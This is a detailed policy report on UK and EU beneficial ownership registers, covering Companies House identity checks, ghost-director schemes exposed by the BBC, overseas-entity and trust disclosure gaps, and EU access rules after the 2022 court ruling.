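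Companies House aims for every company to be compliant, or on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark the public entries of people who miss their deadlines. These marks could be more useful than small fines, because a bank or supplier would see them before dealing with the company.

### Early filing and high-risk agents

Companies House had let people verify their identity voluntarily from April 2025, so many directors would presumably have done so eventually without a legal deadline. *Enforcement and Evasion in Beneficial Ownership Registers* (Bomare, Collin and Nappert, 2026) estimates how much the legal requirement itself changed the behaviour of British companies and the people behind them once it became binding. The study, from the International Tax Observatory, a research laboratory at the Paris School of Economics, also examines whether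 companies found ways to postpone the requirement and which ACSPs checked which owners.

Verification rates rose by 46.2 percentage points among beneficial owners who were also directors. Estimates of the rise among directors range from 12.8 to 53.0 points. These figures don't show what share of each group ended up verified.

The phased timetable sets deadlines by statement dates and birthdays, which have little to do with anyone's honesty, so a rise that coincides with a deadline is more likely to come from the law than from a general change of attitude. It seems safe to conclude that the legal requirement worked. However, the 46.2-point figure is a poor guide to owners who stay off the board, the people a beneficial ownership register is most needed to reveal.

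Some companies postponed the check by filing their annual statement early. A company whose statement was due in December 2025 could file at the start of November, before the requirement began, without giving any codes. Its next statement would not be due until November 2026, almost a year after its directors would otherwise have had to verify. Companies were 5.4 to 12.6 percentage points more likely to use this loophole, and some kinds of company used it more than others.

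Early filing was legal, and an accountant might have suggested it to spare a client a task that winter. The paper still recommends that Companies House treat it as a risk signal when choosing whom to investigate. That is sensible if it leads to a closer look rather than a penalty. The loophole mattered mainly during the transition, because a company that filed early in November 2025 would owe another statement a year later. New companies could not use it, since their directors had to verify their identities before registration.

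The results on ACSPs suggest a more lasting weakness. Bomare, Collin and Nappert gave each provider a risk score, and the riskiest tenth made 40.7% of ACSPs' checks on beneficial owners based abroad. Higher-risk providers also made a larger share of these checks than of the checks on owners in the UK.

A high score does not prove that an ACSP did a bad check, and a few very large firms could handle many of the checks in any group. Foreign owners also have honest reasons to use an agent. The bank-details and Post Office options are only for people who live in the UK, so someone abroad without a biometric passport may have little choice. But foreign owners are harder for British investigators to question, and the concentration means that much of what the register shows about them depends on the firms that most need supervision. ACSPs are also paid by the clients they check, which gives a careless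 one a reason to accept doubtful documents.

The paper concludes that the checks meaningfully improve the reliability of the register, which is right as far as identities go. It also recommends closer supervision of authorised corporate service providers (ACSPs) and a separate search for suspicious patterns of ownership, because identity verification alone cannot detect such patterns.

### Real people who sell their names

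Criminals who can no longer use an invented director can pay a real person to be one. These "muppets", often recruited through Facebook, lend their names to companies that someone else controls. Before the first ACSPs could register, Tax Policy Associates' *How criminals use "muppets" to commit corporate fraud* (2025) predicted a surge in their use.

A market for these names already existed. In early November 2025, shortly before the checks became compulsory, the BBC's *Criminal network behind UK mini-marts enables migrants to work illegally* described a network of "ghost directors" who fronted small shops, barbers and car washes. The investigation shows what the service cost and how it worked, but it came too early to show whether the checks increased demand.

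For four months the BBC monitored a Facebook group that advertised businesses for sale. Two undercover reporters posed as asylum seekers who wanted to run a shop and sell illegal cigarettes, and contacted sellers in Crewe, Hull and Liverpool. The Crewe shopkeeper offered his business for £18,000 in cash. He said he paid a man about £250 a month to appear on the official papers, and that the man probably had 40 to 50 shops in his name.

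The reporters found on the Companies House register that this man was a director of more than 50 other businesses. When a reporter called him, he said the shop did not belong to him and offered to keep it in his name for £250 to £300 a month. Company filings led the BBC to a second man, who had replaced him as director at seven businesses and was responsible for 25 mini-marts. "I just put the shops under my name for people," the second man told a reporter. The BBC connected more than 100 directorships to four people, and Barrow thought the wider network could include hundreds of businesses.

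The first man later told the BBC that the shops had nothing to do with him and that he had asked Companies House to remove his name. The second denied all the allegations. Their recorded offers are still much stronger evidence of a nominee arrangement than a long list of directorships would be.

A ghost director who charged 50 shops £250 a month each to front them would receive £150,000 a year if they all paid. The fines in the September 2026 prosecutions are small by comparison, and he can avoid them by verifying his identity, which is free and meets the new law's identity requirement.

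Identity checks would have made parts of this scheme harder. The BBC found that companies typically lasted about a year, then dissolved and reappeared under slightly different names. The directors' own names and birthdays also changed slightly, which a single personal code for each director would expose or prevent. The man with more than 50 businesses began a five-year ban from acting as a company officer in October 2024, yet the register still listed him as an active director of several companies. Companies House has been able to reject new appointments of disqualified directors to existing companies since March 2024, and verified identities make banned people easier to recognise.

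The network could respond by spreading the companies among more people. In a second report, the BBC filmed a self-described accountant offering a ghost director for £400 a month, plus £140 for access to a business bank card. During the meeting he phoned a candidate, who agreed at once even though the reporter said he had no asylum status. Soon afterwards the reporter received the candidate's identity documents on his phone. The candidate had become a director of 20 car washes and mini-marts in the previous 12 months.

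Someone willing to send his documents to a stranger could presumably show them to an ACSP too. The register would then list a verified director for each shop but not the person running it. These men sold their names as directors, which does not by itself make them PSCs, but the identity check is the same for both roles. The government's verification page warns people not to sell or give away their identity, because they will be legally responsible for debts that criminals take out in their name.

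The self-described accountant also said that when the authorities fined a shop for employing people illegally, he could have the fine reassigned to someone else, who would receive £2,000 to £3,000 for accepting it. These fines could reach £60,000. He later denied every allegation, and the BBC did not follow such a transfer to completion, so it is unclear whether the method worked. If it did, investigators who followed the official papers would have found a real person who had accepted the blame but had never run the shop.

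## Overseas companies that own UK property, and the agents who check them

Foreign companies that own land in the UK have a separate register, the Register of Overseas Entities, which Companies House opened on 1 August 2022. Before such a company can register, a regulated agent must verify what the company declares about its owners, which involves more than an identity check. The government had promised such a register in 2016, but Parliament did not pass the law until March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine, when ministers wanted to find and freeze property belonging to people connected with the war.

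### Who must register

The duty applies to companies and other legal entities formed outside the UK that own UK land or want to buy it. In England and Wales it covers land acquired since 1 January 1999, including longer leases, as the law firm Stewarts explains. Before that date the land registry did not ask buyers where they were incorporated, so it has no full list of older foreign owners. Existing owners had until 31 January 2023 to register, according to Transparency International UK's *Through the Keyhole* (2024), and must update their entries every year.

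The tests for a beneficial owner copy the five conditions for a PSC. One difference is that an overseas entity with no owner to declare must name its managing officers instead.

The UK can put pressure on a foreign company through the land it owns here, even if British courts never reach the people behind it. HM Land Registry, which records who owns land in England and Wales, can block a sale by a company that has not registered. Owners who want to sell therefore have a strong reason to register, but a family that plans to keep its London house for decades has much less reason to do so. Knowingly filing false information carries the same maximum prison sentence as under the PSC rules.

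### What the agent has to check

The agent must be based in the UK, be supervised under the money-laundering rules and verify every declared owner and managing officer, according to Companies House's *Find a UK-regulated agent to verify information for an overseas entity* (2024). Under Companies House's *Agent assurance codes*, the agent also must not be a relative or close associate of the person being verified. This work is separate from the identity checks that authorised corporate service providers (ACSPs) carry out for British companies.

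If Martin Reeve had put his flat into a company in the British Virgin Islands, with Joan Pell as its only shareholder and declared owner, the agent would have to check more than her passport.

| Question | Identity check for a British company | Agent's check for an overseas entity |
|---|---|---|
| Is the named person real? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person meet the condition claimed, such as holding over 25% of the shares? | No | Yes |
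| If the owner is a trustee, who else is involved in the trust? | No | Yes |
| Has the company left out another owner? | No | No |
| If the company says it has no beneficial owner, is that true? | No | No |

Pell would still pass, because her share certificate is real. The duty to look for a missing owner falls on the company, which must take reasonable steps to identify everyone who qualifies. *Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023), a study of the register by researchers at the London School of Economics and the University of Warwick, cites an earlier review which concluded that the agents' checks work for confirming a person's identity but not their status as a beneficial owner.

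The offence of making a false filing applies to agents as well as to the company, and the Law Society, which represents solicitors, cautioned its members against taking on the work because of this risk. Slovakia also makes its verifiers liable. But an agent who accurately confirms that Pell holds the shares has not made a false statement about them.

### How many properties have an identifiable owner

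Advani and colleagues tested the register as it stood on 1 August 2023, six months after the deadline. They took the land registry's list of titles in England and Wales owned by foreign companies and looked for each company among the 28,897 entities registered at Companies House. The two datasets shared no reference number, so the researchers had to match companies by name, using software that tolerates small spelling differences.

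The software found no match for about 5,500 companies. Some of these had bought before 1999 and did not have to register, and others had sold their land but were still on the list. To estimate how many matches the software had missed, the researchers searched by hand for a random 100 of the unmatched companies and found 13. Their cautious estimate subtracts 300 companies for old purchases, 800 for sales and 1,100 for missed matches, which leaves about 3,300 that had apparently broken the law by not registering. Their upper estimate is 4,900. Together these companies held 9,000 to 13,000 properties.

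Failure to register explains only a small part of the missing ownership information. Of the 152,000 properties in foreign companies' names, 71% had no adequate public information about who owned them, and trusts were the largest single reason. In a trust, one person (the trustee) holds and manages property for the benefit of others (the beneficiaries), usually on terms set by whoever provided it (the settlor). Trustees are often professionals with no personal connection to the family or the money.

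| What the register lacked | Properties | Share of the 152,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Public details of a trust in the ownership structure | at least 69,000 | 45% |
| – a declared owner is a trustee | 54,000 | 36% |
| – the overseas company is itself a trustee or nominee | at least 18,000 | 12% |
| – the company calls itself a nominee | 3,000 | 2% |
| Any entry, apparently in breach of the law | 9,000–13,000 | 6–9% |
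| Any declared beneficial owner | 10,600 | 7% |
| A legal ground for naming a company as owner | 8,000 | 5% |
| Anyone with a financial stake, as opposed to control | 7,300 | 5% |

The rows overlap because the 3,000 nominee properties are part of the 18,000. The nominee figure is a minimum, since the researchers identified nominee companies only by the word "nominee" in their names. A company called Tarn Street Holdings would not have counted, regardless of what Pell had signed.

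When a declared owner is a trustee, the company must give Companies House the details of the trust, but in 2023 the public could not see them. When the overseas company is itself the trustee, the entry can mislead because it names the people who own the trustee company, who may have no interest in the property. The researchers estimate that no part of government had the trust's details for about 17,000 of these properties. The tax authority, HMRC, keeps its own register of trusts, but foreign trusts with no UK tax to pay had to join it only if they had acquired UK property since October 2020.

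The 71% figure depends on a demanding standard. A property passes only if the public can identify someone who benefits from it and rule out hidden co-owners. An entry fails if it names only a person who controls the company but has no share in its profits. That seems too strict if the aim is to find out who makes a company's decisions. The government objected to the standard for other reasons. It argued that the register is meant to show who owns the company, not who benefits from the land, and that it is enough for the authorities to see trust details. Advani and colleagues repeated the calculation on the government's terms and still found essential information missing for 31% of properties.

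### Access to trust details since 2025

A minister told the House of Lords in February 2025 that the rules had kept trust details private because many people use trusts for legitimate reasons, but that this anonymity also makes assets easier to hide. Parallel Parliament's *Register of Overseas Entities (Protection and Trusts) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025) records the debate. Since 31 August 2025, anyone has been able to apply to see the trust details for £55 per overseas entity.

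Anyone can ask for details of a trust linked to one company without giving a reason, unless they want details of a child. Those who ask about several companies must show a legitimate interest by explaining in writing why they suspect money laundering, tax evasion, terrorist financing or a breach of sanctions. If Companies House approves the request, it provides the name, nationality, role, and month and year of birth of each person in the trust. A decision can take up to eight weeks.

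At first, applicants also had to name the trust, which outsiders often could not do, and having a child among the beneficiaries could block the whole disclosure. According to *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, both restrictions ended on 9 July 2026. Companies House now removes the child's details and releases the rest.

These changes help someone who already suspects a particular company, but they do little for searches like the one Global Witness ran on the PSC register, which used the data to find suspicious companies. Requesting the trust details of all 5,800 entities that had a trustee as a declared owner in 2023 would cost about £319,000, and the applicant would need grounds for suspicion before seeing any of those details.

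The rules have also changed for companies that are trustees. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, the UK Government (2026) confirmed that it would extend HMRC's trust register, and the right to apply for access to it, to all overseas trusts that hold UK land. But if a trustee is the PSC of a British company, the company still does not have to name the beneficiaries unless they have significant influence or control over the trust. Advani and colleagues had warned that an owner could avoid reporting the trust by placing a British company between the overseas entity and the trustee.

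### The companies linked to Douglas Barrowman

Douglas Barrowman's Knox group, which has offices on the Isle of Man, sets up and manages companies. Tax Policy Associates' *Douglas Barrowman* (2024) alleges that 27 companies connected with him or the group broke the ownership disclosure rules, including 13 offshore companies that own UK property. It accepts that some of the companies may belong to Knox's clients rather than to Barrowman.

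One of the 13, Chester Ventures Limited, had paid £9.25 million for a house in Belgravia, London, according to a Financial Times report of December 2022. In early January 2024, its entry on the overseas register listed its owners as Knox House Trustees Limited, on the Isle of Man, and "Soldaldo PTC Limited", with the company number 1814078. Tax Policy Associates found no such company as the second, but found a Soldaldo (PTC) Limited in the British Virgin Islands with the number 1814077, and concluded that the entry was a typing error.

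In the week before the analysis appeared, Chester Ventures changed its entry to name a single British company, Knox House Trustees (UK) Limited, whose PSC was an accountant named Arthur Lancaster. The PSC register keeps past entries, which showed that Barrowman had been Knox House Trustees' PSC from June 2020 until 10 February 2023, when Lancaster replaced him.

Lancaster was also the declared PSC of PPE Medpro, a company that sold protective equipment to the government during the Covid-19 pandemic. Barrowman had long denied any connection with the company, but in December 2023 he told the BBC that he was its ultimate beneficial owner. Tax Policy Associates inferred that Lancaster was also a "front man" at Knox House Trustees (UK), and that Barrowman should have appeared as an owner of Chester Ventures.

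The evidence for the filing errors is stronger than the evidence for hidden control, because a company number that matches no record is wrong whoever owns the house. The claim about Barrowman is inferred from a pattern. The PPE Medpro admission makes it plausible, but he could have given up control of the trust company in February 2023. As with Pell, proving that he kept it would take evidence from outside the registers.

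The outsiders also had a head start because newspapers had already connected Barrowman with the properties, so Tax Policy Associates knew whose name to look for. It compared the land registry, the overseas register, the PSC register and the Isle of Man's company records, and readers sent it tips. Someone who started from the Chester Ventures entry alone would have found a trust company and an accountant, with no obvious reason to doubt either.

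The land registry comparison also revealed a company that was not on the overseas register. Charleston Properties Limited, an Isle of Man company, bought a Chelsea flat for £5.8 million in 2014. It was still the flat's registered owner, but Isle of Man records showed that it had ceased to exist in June 2021.

FCLS Group Limited was the agent for Chester Ventures. It had also acted for the two British Virgin Islands companies that owned another Belgravia house, where Barrowman and his wife, Michelle Mone, reportedly sometimes lived. Tax Policy Associates' *Douglas Barrowman unlawfully hid the ownership of another company* (2023) describes their filings. The two companies held the house as trustees of the Belgravia Trust and declared no beneficial owner. The trust had its own entry, which listed it as a limited company owned by the same two companies.

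Tax Policy Associates alleged that FCLS verified nothing and had probably committed an offence, and it called on Companies House to revoke the firm's status as an agent. A reader then pointed out, and Tax Policy Associates agreed, that an agent does not have to verify a statement that there are no beneficial owners, or search for owners whom the company has left out. This weakens the case against FCLS over the missing human owner, but not over the company that apparently did not exist or the trust described as a company.

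Tax Policy Associates asked Knox and FCLS to comment on the earlier article, which records no reply from either. Barrowman said in the BBC interview that he did not want the press to know about his business activities, and that senior staff in family offices around the world commonly hold the appointments in the owner's companies. Tax Policy Associates replied that staff can be directors or shareholders, but that the real owner must still appear on the register, as Richard Branson and James Dyson do for their companies.

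The main later proceedings concern PPE Medpro, not the property filings. In 2025 the High Court ordered the company to repay £122 million for surgical gowns, and it went into liquidation that December with less than £1 million on its balance sheet. Jones (2026), in *Mone and Barrowman sued personally as liquidators chase PPE Medpro millions*, reports that the liquidators are suing five companies and six people, including Barrowman, Mone and Lancaster. The report carries no response from these three, who were approached for comment. The National Crime Agency's criminal investigation into PPE Medpro was still open in June 2026. Jones mentions no charges over the overseas register.

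### Where the chain reaches the Crown Dependencies

Another company in the 2024 analysis, APVCo 19 Ltd, owned property in Scotland and named Sallagh Limited, an Isle of Man company, as its beneficial owner. Tax Policy Associates says the law does not allow this. The British registers do not show who owns Sallagh, and the Isle of Man does not let the public see its ownership data.

The Isle of Man, Jersey and Guernsey are Crown Dependencies, which are self-governing islands outside the UK. In 2019 all three promised public registers of company owners. After a legal challenge in the EU, they suspended those plans and promised instead to follow the EU's approach, which opens the data to people with a legitimate interest. Transparency International UK's *Opening Up Offshore Secrecy II* (November 2026) found that none of the three had brought this access into force, although the deadline for EU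 countries was 10 July.

The islands do collect the information. The same assessment rates their definitions and enforcement powers well, and their own authorities and regulated businesses can see the data. In Isle of Man Today's *Claims hundreds of UK companies could be using Isle of Man*, an Isle of Man spokesman responded to wider claims by Tax Policy Associates by saying that law enforcement agencies have full access at all times. The lack of access therefore mainly affects outsiders, but it was outsiders who found the discrepancies in the Chester Ventures filings.

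The planned access would not let them repeat that work. Under the islands' proposals, only journalists and civil society groups engaged in preventing money laundering, and some businesses that check customers' identities, could apply, and officials would decide case by case. The data would leave out former owners and the dates ownership changed, though the most useful clue in the Chester Ventures case was a former owner and the date someone replaced him. In Jersey and the Isle of Man, owners could also ask for personal information about whoever had looked them up, which may discourage people from investigating dangerous owners.

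Guernsey's government announced in November 2026 that UK law enforcement would get direct access to its register, and that journalists, academics and campaigners in the UK and the other Crown Dependencies could apply for access. Guernsey Press' *P&R agrees move for more transparency about owners* (2026) reports that the changes should take effect later in 2027, with most applications decided within ten working days. Guernsey has said it will not disclose applicants' details.

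The British Virgin Islands, a UK Overseas Territory and the home of Soldaldo (PTC) Limited, has moved faster. By November 2026 it had opened its register to people with a legitimate interest. A minister welcomed the change that month in UK Parliament's *Cayman Islands* (2026), but repeated that the UK's objective is fully public registers. The UK can do little more than urge the Crown Dependencies to make their registers public, since it does not normally legislate on their domestic affairs without their consent.

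Even when a property's owner is known, its finances can stay hidden. A 2022 report on Manchester Life, a housing partnership between Manchester City Council and investors from Abu Dhabi, traced homes worth nearly £350 million through Jersey companies to the Abu Dhabi United Group. Adam Leaver, who co-wrote the report, complains that Jersey's rules still hide the companies' accounts, so outsiders cannot work out how much each party gained from the deal. Jersey's government replied that parties to a contract should make their own enquiries and that it is for the UK to decide what its public authorities must disclose, according to Sharp's *‘Do your own due diligence’, government says over Jersey disclosure concerns* (2026).

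## EU registers before and after the 2022 court ruling

For less than three years, EU law required every member state to let anyone look up the beneficial owners of its companies. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, struck down that requirement on 22 November 2022. The case led the Crown Dependencies to suspend their plans for public registers. The EU has since replaced public access with access for people with a legitimate interest, meaning a recognised reason to want the information. It has also given registrars more powers to check what companies file, but most of these start only in July 2027.

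### How the registers opened

An EU directive sets goals that each member state must meet through its own laws. The fourth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in May 2015, required each state to keep a central register of beneficial owners. The authorities could search it without restriction, and banks, notaries and lawyers could use it when checking their customers. Anyone else had to demonstrate a legitimate interest, a term the directive did not define. According to Transparency International EU's *Public access to beneficial ownership registers in the European Union* (2026), national rules diverged widely as a result, and some restrictions were arbitrary.

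The fifth directive, from 2018, removed the condition, and member states had until January 2020 to comply. Any member of the public could then see an owner's name, month and year of birth, nationality and country of residence, and the nature and size of the stake. States could still charge a fee or make users register. They could also hide an entry in exceptional cases, for example if the owner was a child or at risk of kidnapping. According to the directive's preamble, quoted by the Court of Justice of the European Union in *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), journalists and campaigners would scrutinise the data and openness could be a powerful deterrent.

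More than a year after the deadline, nine EU states, including Italy and Spain, still had no public register, according to Transparency International's *404 beneficial owner not found*. Most of the others charged for access or required users to sign up. Few outsiders could therefore do with EU data what Global Witness had done with the UK's free download.

### OpenLux

Luxembourg was an exception. Its large financial industry holds investments for foreign owners, and the country put their names online under a January 2019 law. The website let users search by company but not by person, so reporters at the French newspaper Le Monde copied the entries in bulk and made them searchable by owner. They and partners in other countries published the results as OpenLux in February 2021.

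The journalists found Luxembourg companies that Italian mafia figures had used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Public Beneficial Ownership*. Transparency International EU adds that the investigation showed how the country's corporate services industry handled the wealth of foreigners linked to corruption, embezzlement and tax crime. Some people with good reason to hide had evidently declared their real names, perhaps because they feared the penalty for lying or did not expect anyone to search the whole register.

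Other owners may have left. In 2020, the year after the register opened, company deletions in Luxembourg rose sharply and exceeded new registrations for the first time in the country's history. Transparency International EU treats this as a sign of how much the country's financial system had kept secret. It could be, but 2020 was also the first year of the pandemic, and a new filing duty gives honest owners a reason to close companies they no longer use. The fall in Scottish limited partnerships is better evidence that owners were avoiding disclosure, because similar partnerships without the duty became more popular at the same time. There is no such comparison for Luxembourg, and the deletions do not show where the assets went.

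### What the court decided in 2022

The cases that closed the registers to the public began in Luxembourg. As Zigo recounts in *CJEU* (2023), an article in the Bratislava Law Review, a property company asked the registrar to hide the entry for its owner, known in court as WM. The company argued that publication exposed WM and his family to kidnapping and blackmail because he was an executive who often travelled to unstable countries with high crime. Another company, Sovim, argued that publishing its owner's details to everyone violated the owner's rights, but it did not claim any special danger. The registrar refused both requests. WM and Sovim sued, and the Luxembourg District Court asked the Court of Justice to interpret the EU rules and decide whether public access was valid.

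The case concerned the rights to private and family life (Article 7) and to the protection of personal data (Article 8) in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. A law may limit these rights if it defines the limits, leaves the core of the rights intact, serves an aim that the EU recognises and goes no further than that aim justifies.

The court first found that publication interfered with both rights, even though the data concerned business activities and whether or not anyone had suffered from it. It called the interference serious because an unlimited number of people could work out how wealthy an owner was and where they had invested. They could also keep the data and pass it on, which left owners little defence against misuse.

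The court then accepted much of the argument for the registers. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20* (2022), preventing money laundering and terrorist financing is important enough to justify even a serious interference, and public access helps to achieve this aim. But the judges rejected transparency as an aim in its own right. In their view, that principle applies to public institutions and public money, and the owners of private companies have no such link to the state.

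Public access failed the next test, strict necessity. A measure passes this test only if nothing less intrusive would reasonably work as well, and the obvious alternative was the 2015 rule. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, told the court that it had considered a uniform definition of legitimate interest but dropped the idea because even a defined test would be hard to apply and could lead to arbitrary decisions. The judges replied that the difficulty of writing a definition did not justify giving everyone access. They said that journalists and civil society groups working against money laundering had a legitimate interest anyway, as did people likely to do business with a company. The preamble's statements that public access "can contribute" to fighting crime and "would also help" investigations did not prove that such access was strictly necessary.

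Finally, the court weighed the harm against the benefit. It considered fighting money laundering to be mainly a job for the authorities and banks, which could see the data in any case. Opening the registers to everyone was a considerably more serious interference than the 2015 rule, and the court found no extra benefit large enough to offset it. It also objected that the directive required states to publish "at least" certain data, which left the upper limit unclear. The court found that optional registration for users and exemptions for owners in danger did not reduce the harm enough.

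Ten months before the ruling, Giovanni Pitruzzella, the Advocate General who advised the court on the case, had recommended smaller changes. He called the interference moderate and wanted only to strike out the open-ended "at least" and have users identify themselves before searching. Agence Europe's *Court of Justice Advocate General validates EU law on public access* reports that he thought dropping the legitimate-interest test was strictly necessary.

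### Privacy and its critics

The privacy argument applies to people who have done nothing wrong, such as an honest owner of a company like Tarn Street. If the register named Martin Reeve as its sole owner, anyone who found the company in the land registry would know what he owned and roughly what it was worth. Publication is also hard to reverse. The OpenLux reporters copied the whole register, and a kidnapper could do the same. If WM was right about the danger, hiding his entry after that would do little good. The court's solution lets the specialists keep their access and mainly shuts out people with no connection to fighting financial crime or to the company. The court had taken a similar view in an earlier case involving public money, which concerned publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients.

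Campaigners reply that the danger is hypothetical. Transparency International EU says there is no evidence that disclosure has led to privacy problems. The registers do not list an owner's total wealth or a company's assets, and owners can usually give a work address. The group also argues that a company is legally separate from the people who form it and relies on state systems, so information about who owns it belongs to the public sphere. This last argument is strong for limited liability companies, because their owners receive a valuable protection from the state and could be asked for something in return. The point about wealth is weaker for a company like Tarn Street, whose only asset is listed in the land registry.

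The court's reasoning also drew criticism. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *The European Court of Justice’s Invalidation of Public Beneficial Ownership Registries* (2022) argues that the judges conceded that public access does something extra to prevent crime, but never asked, as they should have, whether a less intrusive measure could achieve that extra effect. The post also calls the court's account of the harm speculative, though it admits that EU officials had supported the benefits with little more than speculation.

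Neither side had good data. Kidnappers leave no record of where they found a victim's name, so the lack of reported cases linked to registers does not prove there were none. But the UK had published the owners of its companies for more than six years by the time of the ruling, and by the end of 2018 only 72 people had obtained full protection from publication. That suggests few owners could show a serious risk of violence, though the UK's test is narrow and some at-risk owners may not have applied.

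The practical objection to the ruling is stronger. OpenLux and Global Witness's study both depended on searching an entire register, which researchers can't do if they must justify each request. The court's compromise could work if journalists had quick access to whole registers, but at first they often had no access at all. At least eight countries suspended public access immediately, and journalists and civil society groups lost it too, even though the court had said they had a legitimate interest. Another fourteen formally kept their registers public, although fees and identity requirements remained common. Even Open Ownership, which promotes disclosure, responded in *Striking a balance* by calling for more nuanced ways to give people the data they need while protecting other rights.

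### Two rulings in 2026

On 21 May 2026 the court confirmed that access limited to people with a legitimate interest is lawful. Several Italian trust companies had objected to registering the clients behind their "trust mandates", under which the trust company manages assets in its own name but the client still owns them. According to Kanstinger (2026), in *ECJ*, they challenged the rule that treats such mandates like trusts, whose registers had never been open to the general public.

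The judges held that mandates can count as trust-like arrangements even though ownership does not change hands, because they can hide the real owner just as well. They found the access rules compatible with the Charter, since outsiders had to show an interest and owners at serious risk could ask for an exemption. They described scrutiny by these outsiders as an extra layer of oversight. Italy lost on one point. Its chambers of commerce may decide who gets an exemption, but an owner who is refused one must be able to ask a court for temporary protection while it reviews the decision.

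The second ruling limits what states may publish on their own initiative. A Latvian law put the details of all shareholders in public limited companies online, including their identity numbers, and let anonymous users download them in bulk. Seventeen minority shareholders complained. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (3 September 2026) that EU data protection law does not allow such unconditional access, even to fight money laundering or enforce sanctions.

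The 2022 judgment removed the EU requirement to open the registers, but a state could still argue that its own law allowed it to. The Latvian case makes that argument much harder to defend. It may not settle the matter for beneficial owners, because a minority shareholder with no influence has a stronger claim to privacy than someone who controls a company. But the court's main objection, that a legitimate-interest test would be less intrusive, applies to both.

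### Who may look now

The sixth anti-money-laundering directive, adopted in 2024, attempts a definition of "legitimate interest", which the Commission once thought unworkable. Article 12, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Specific access rules to beneficial ownership registers for persons with legitimate interest* (2024), lists groups that states must treat as having such an interest. The table shows the main groups outside EU governments.

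| Who is asking | Must show a link to the particular company? | Can see past owners? | Can the owner find out who looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists whose work is connected with fighting money laundering | No | Yes | Only their occupation |
| Civil society groups and academics with the same connection | No | Yes | Only their function |
| People likely to do business with the company | Yes | No | Yes |
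| Banks and other regulated firms outside the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Anti-money-laundering authorities outside the EU | Yes | Yes | Investigators can ask for secrecy |

The list also includes public bodies that award contracts or EU funds, and firms that sell customer-checking tools to banks. Anyone else can apply for access case by case. Everyone with access can see the same basic data that the fifth directive made public, and the registrar must not alert the company to the search. Those entitled to see past owners also receive a description of the company's control structure, and their access covers companies dissolved in the previous five years. The Chester Ventures case showed that this addition is useful.

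The presumption for journalists and campaigners is close to what Transparency International had requested in *Legitimate interest 2.0*. Another article of the directive, *Exceptions to the access rules to beneficial ownership registers* (2024), requires states to provide exemptions for owners who are children or who face a disproportionate risk of fraud, kidnapping or violence.

Since 10 November 2026, registrars have had to answer an application within 12 working days, which they can extend by another 12. If they approve it, they issue a certificate that lasts three years, and they must answer the holder's later requests within seven working days. Transparency International EU's *European Union’s regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) also explains that a registrar must accept another member state's proof of the applicant's function or occupation. A journalist approved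 in Austria should therefore not have to prove her occupation again in Spain, but a prospective business partner approved in Austria would still have to show a connection to the Spanish company.

Before these rules were due, getting access could be slow. For *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules*, Transparency International applied to registers in 14 countries in 2025. Sweden granted access at once and Belgium in under a week, while France and Austria took about 20 days. Germany had not replied to a request made in March 2025. Hungary took four months to refuse, asking for proof of close ties to the company, and Ireland refused because the request did not link the company to a convicted person or to assets in a high-risk country. Nearly all the online portals required an electronic ID from an EU country, which shut out journalists from elsewhere. No country supplied the dates when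 owners had changed.

This was one organisation's experience, and a local reporter with the right ID might have got access. But Transparency International is the kind of applicant the court had in mind in 2022, so the refusals show that the court's statement about civil society achieved little without detailed rules.

### Where the new access rules stand

Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put the detailed access rules into national law. On 25 September the Commission sent formal letters to the 18 states that had not reported fully doing so, including Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands and Poland. They had two months to respond. If their answers do not satisfy the Commission, it can issue a formal opinion and eventually take them to the Court of Justice. In 2025 it had already opened proceedings against 11 states for failing to report that they had fully adopted the rules on basic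 legitimate-interest access, which had an earlier deadline.

Abbott Pugh (2026), in *Two months on*, checked what each of the 18 countries had done by the end of the two months. Only Austria had a new system in operation. Its rules took effect on 5 November 2026 and provide for decisions in 12 working days and certificates valid across the EU. Greece had passed a law but not yet opened its access route. Germany, Poland and the Netherlands had bills in parliament, Bulgaria had finished a consultation, and Estonia had announced a change of plan. Abbott Pugh found no new steps in the other 11.

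A country can receive a letter even if its register is open to some people. France and Luxembourg received letters although both already gave some people access on grounds of legitimate interest. Their laws may not match every article, or they may not have sent the Commission the paperwork. Czechia, which also received a letter, had closed its register to the general public in December 2025, three years after the judgment.

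### What the 2024 rules add on accuracy

None of these access rules makes an entry more likely to be true. If Tarn Street were an EU company, a journalist with a new certificate would find Joan Pell's name, as anyone could have before 2022. Open registers let outsiders catch some false entries. Closing them removes that check, though registrars and banks have other ways to find errors. In *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*, written a year after the judgment, Transparency International raised concerns about incomplete data as well as access, citing its own findings in France.

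The 2024 package contains a regulation as well as the sixth directive. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, giving the whole EU a single definition of a beneficial owner. The definition covers anyone who has a stake of 25% or more in a company and anyone who controls it, meaning they can exercise significant influence and impose relevant decisions. Companies must apply the ownership and control tests in parallel, so a company that finds a 30% shareholder must still check whether anyone else controls it. Control can come from owning more than half the shares, from family relationships, or from formal or informal nominee arrangements.

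Companies must report changes within 28 days and review their information at least once a year. Foreign companies will also have to register if they buy EU property, win a public contract or become customers of an EU bank. The same will apply if they buy a car for at least €250,000 or a boat or aircraft for at least €7.5 million. The UK's overseas register is narrower and covers only land.

The regulation requires nominee shareholders and directors to tell the company that they are nominees and whom they act for (Official Journal of the European Union, *Nominee obligations*, 2024). The company must pass this on to the register, and to its bank during customer checks. The duty should produce useful information about professional nominees with a business to protect. It would work less well for Tarn Street because Pell, as the only director, would be making the disclosure to herself and then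 deciding whether to file it.

**Checks by the registrar.** *Central beneficial ownership registers* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024), Article 10 of the directive, requires registrars to verify information within a reasonable time after a company files it, and regularly after that. Checks should be more thorough and frequent for riskier types of company. Registrars must have software to compare entries with other sources, and the power to request information from other registers, including those abroad. They can demand board minutes, contracts and powers of attorney from a company and its owners. They can also inspect its business premises or registered office, directly or by applying to another authority such as a court. If the information is wrong, they can refuse or suspend the company's proof of registration and impose penalties, again through another authority if necessary.

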